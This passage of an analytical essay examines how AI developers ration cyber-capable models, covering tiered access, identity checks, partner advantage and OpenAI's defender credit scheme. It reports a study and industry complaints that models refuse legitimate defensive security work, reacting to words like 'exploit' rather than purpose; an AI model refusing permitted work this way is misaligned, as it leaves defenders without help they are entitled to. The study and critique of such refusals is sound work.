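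Wider access wouldn't satisfy everyone. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, found the vetted programmes patronising, but his team prefers local models for finding and exploiting flaws because it doesn't want sensitive discoveries to reach an AI developer's servers. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, told TechCrunch that he uses AI to understand code and build tools but finds the flaws himself.

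Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system. They refused none about reading logs. Models were 2.72 times more likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the student explained that she was defending the system.

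The students' experience suggests that the models responded more to the words in a request than to its purpose. But everyone in the sample was a defender, so the study can't show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped. It also doesn't measure refusals under Daybreak or Anthropic's current tiers. The most relevant figure for Blue is still OpenAI's own, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2.0% of advanced requests, barely more than it did for the public.

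Even companies with privileged access have complained about refusals. Cloudflare's *Progetto Glasswing* reports that Mythos Preview refused some legitimate research, although Anthropic had left out the extra safeguards it puts on public models. Cisco was one of Glasswing's launch partners, yet its threat researchers warned in Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* that security teams shouldn't depend on models that may refuse their requests. They advised organisations to record how often models refuse and to plan for it.

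Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can use capable models creates a lopsided disadvantage. He is right about any task that the defender's model refuses to do. Attackers who rely on open-weight models are using tools roughly half a year behind the defender's, but a somewhat weaker model is still more useful if it will do the task.

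Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that developers should stop refusing everyone alike and allocate capabilities according to the user. He doesn't think they should simply remove the guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced tiers that roughly follow the approach he described, so it now matters more how the companies decide who belongs in each tier.

### Private companies as judges

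Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objects to large private companies deciding on their own what is acceptable in security, Begeek reported. OpenAI's published rules partly support his objection. Its support staff can't explain or override a failed identity check, so an applicant who doesn't know why she failed can't contest the reason. A security company that wants to become a Daybreak partner expresses interest, and OpenAI considers whether its work is "a good fit".

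In the developers' defence, they know best what their models can do and how people misuse them, and they take much of the blame if an approved user commits a crime. Letting officials decide who gets access doesn't automatically make the decision more accountable. The US government, for example, published no criteria when it approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

These are good reasons for developers to take part in the decision, but not for them to withhold explanations or refuse appeals. A bank that turns down a loan can tell the applicant which requirement she failed to meet without letting her write its lending policy. Security companies can't always be as open, since an exact explanation might teach a criminal how to pass next time, but they could at least tell an applicant whether the problem was her documents, her account security or her intended use.

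### Partners and their competitors

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June, Axios argued that access to models had become another source of advantage, and that this made Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". OpenAI's pitch to potential partners supports this view. The company invites them to "create differentiated offerings" with its models, which means selling something their competitors can't.

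The same companies also tend to benefit from more than one developer's program. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing, and in August Axios listed them among the companies that could build OpenAI's models into their products. A small competitor with better researchers may still lose a contract because it can't offer the model the customer has read about.

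Reaching small hospitals and utilities through intermediaries gives the companies OpenAI has approved a further advantage, because it sends them customers. If few companies are approved, they can charge more.

OpenAI can reply that partners help it reach people it couldn't serve itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can use Daybreak Blue or Red in products, managed services and work for individual customers. Partners also have to invest before they can offer these services, and fewer would invest if it gave them no advantage over their competitors. Some benefits reach everyone, since a patch for Firefox also protects competitors' customers.

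The reply is more convincing when companies use their access to find flaws in shared software than when they use it to build products. When Axios wrote about the issue in June, it was still unclear whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match. Developers could reduce this risk by admitting any security company that meets the same published requirements. They would still need to start with a few companies, but could announce in advance when the others may apply.

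### Danger as advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. Axios observed that selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", because they can keep hacking tools away from criminals and still make money from them while they consider going public. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI after the Hugging Face break-in, was more critical. It accused a few leading developers of portraying open models as dangerous and their own closed models as protective. It pointed out that in July, users of a closed model caused the attack, other closed models refused to help, and an open model assisted the defence.

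The letter is right about the July attack, but one incident can't show whether open-weight or closed models are more dangerous overall. The closed model in that attack was running with reduced safeguards, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once someone has removed its safeguards.

Carlini's note is a better answer to the charge that the danger was invented. He was known as a sceptic about AI hacking, and he wrote the note to colleagues about a month before Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview. But he works for Anthropic, so AISI's test results are stronger evidence that the danger is real.

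The warnings also did Anthropic considerable harm. Hindustan Times reported that after the government's June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Carlini joined the team sent to Washington to argue that releasing Fable was better for the world than withholding it. The loss of the products from the market makes it less likely that the warnings were an advertising campaign.

A developer's claim can be true even if it is good for business, and the motive behind it matters less than whether outsiders can check it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that OpenAI announced its largest aid scheme for defenders on the day it released Astra. Buyers should judge Astra by independent tests and the aid scheme by what it delivers.

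### What the $1 billion buys

That scheme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, is OpenAI's main answer to the complaint that poorer defenders have to wait. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it on 3 September at a meeting of 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old controller. The credit also costs OpenAI only what it spends to run the models, which may be well below the list price, and it could turn recipients into paying customers.

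Groups that OpenAI prioritises, such as water utilities and open-source maintainers, can register their interest. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that registering "does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access" or a particular timeline, and the form gives no criteria for choosing between applicants.

OpenAI wants defenders to use the whole $1 billion within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. That would pay for more than 800 searches like its $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel. Maintainers couldn't handle the reports from anywhere near that many searches, so the training and technical help in the scheme may matter more than the credits. As of 1 November, OpenAI's Daybreak page still advertised the $1 billion without showing how much defenders had used.

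Smaller schemes show more clearly what help can achieve. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus access and technical assistance. It reports that teams used this support to check their systems and develop patches without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI had earlier set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients it named were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

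OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source software. By 1 November, its programme had reviewed 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%). The acceptance figure is the most useful result from any of the schemes because it counts accepted repairs. The programme had also raised 1,885 possible issues, many of which may still need review or be false alarms.

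Anthropic's first offer favoured organisations that needed money least. For every dollar it donated to open-source security in April, it offered up to $25 in credits to Glasswing members such as Apple and JPMorganChase. Its August open-source fund improved the balance considerably. The April ratio is a poor measure of how much help each group received, because the donations were cash for named recipients, while the credit figure was an upper limit.

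### Rules, reviewers and appeals

Money doesn't determine who gets access. The table lists several ways to make that decision fairer and shows how far each had progressed by the end of November 2026.

| Method | What exists | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic's requirements for each tier; OpenAI's entry conditions; automatic approval of verified government bodies for Daybreak Blue | Criteria for OpenAI's credits and for its choice of partners |
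| Independent reviewers | US government review of applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access | A neutral body that chooses early recipients, which academics proposed in 2021 |
| Appeals | A way for some OpenAI customers to contest a misuse alert by sharing their records | A review of failed identity checks by someone who can overturn them |
| Shared verification | Separate checks by each developer | A common check that several developers accept |

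OpenAI's September policy is the closest it has come to the objective criteria it promised in April. OpenAI says every verified government entity can have Daybreak Blue, at half the standard price. A county water department, for example, doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is important or well connected. OpenAI could write a similar rule for licensed hospitals or for maintainers of open-source projects above a certain number of users. The rule works for Blue because a mistaken approval gives away little. For Red, a developer would still have to review each applicant's security.

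An independent reviewer would be most useful at the level of access that is worth the most to security companies and where developers have the most discretion. The reviewer would need to know what the model can do, have no stake in any applicant, and keep secrets. The US government meets some of these conditions, but it isn't neutral because it also wants to use the models itself. Developers would probably not let an outsider admit a customer against their wishes, since the developers would take the blame for any attack. They could more easily agree to let a reviewer examine rejections, publish how many were mistaken, and send those back to them for a second decision.

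In its action plan, OpenAI proposes that developers share signs of abuse and emerging threats more quickly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, or a similar channel. It doesn't propose sharing decisions about who gets access. If developers shared those too, the researcher could prove her identity once instead of showing her passport to each company, and a criminal expelled by one developer would find it harder to start again with another. But one mistaken rejection could shut the researcher out of every leading model, so developers should give applicants a working appeals process before sharing decisions.
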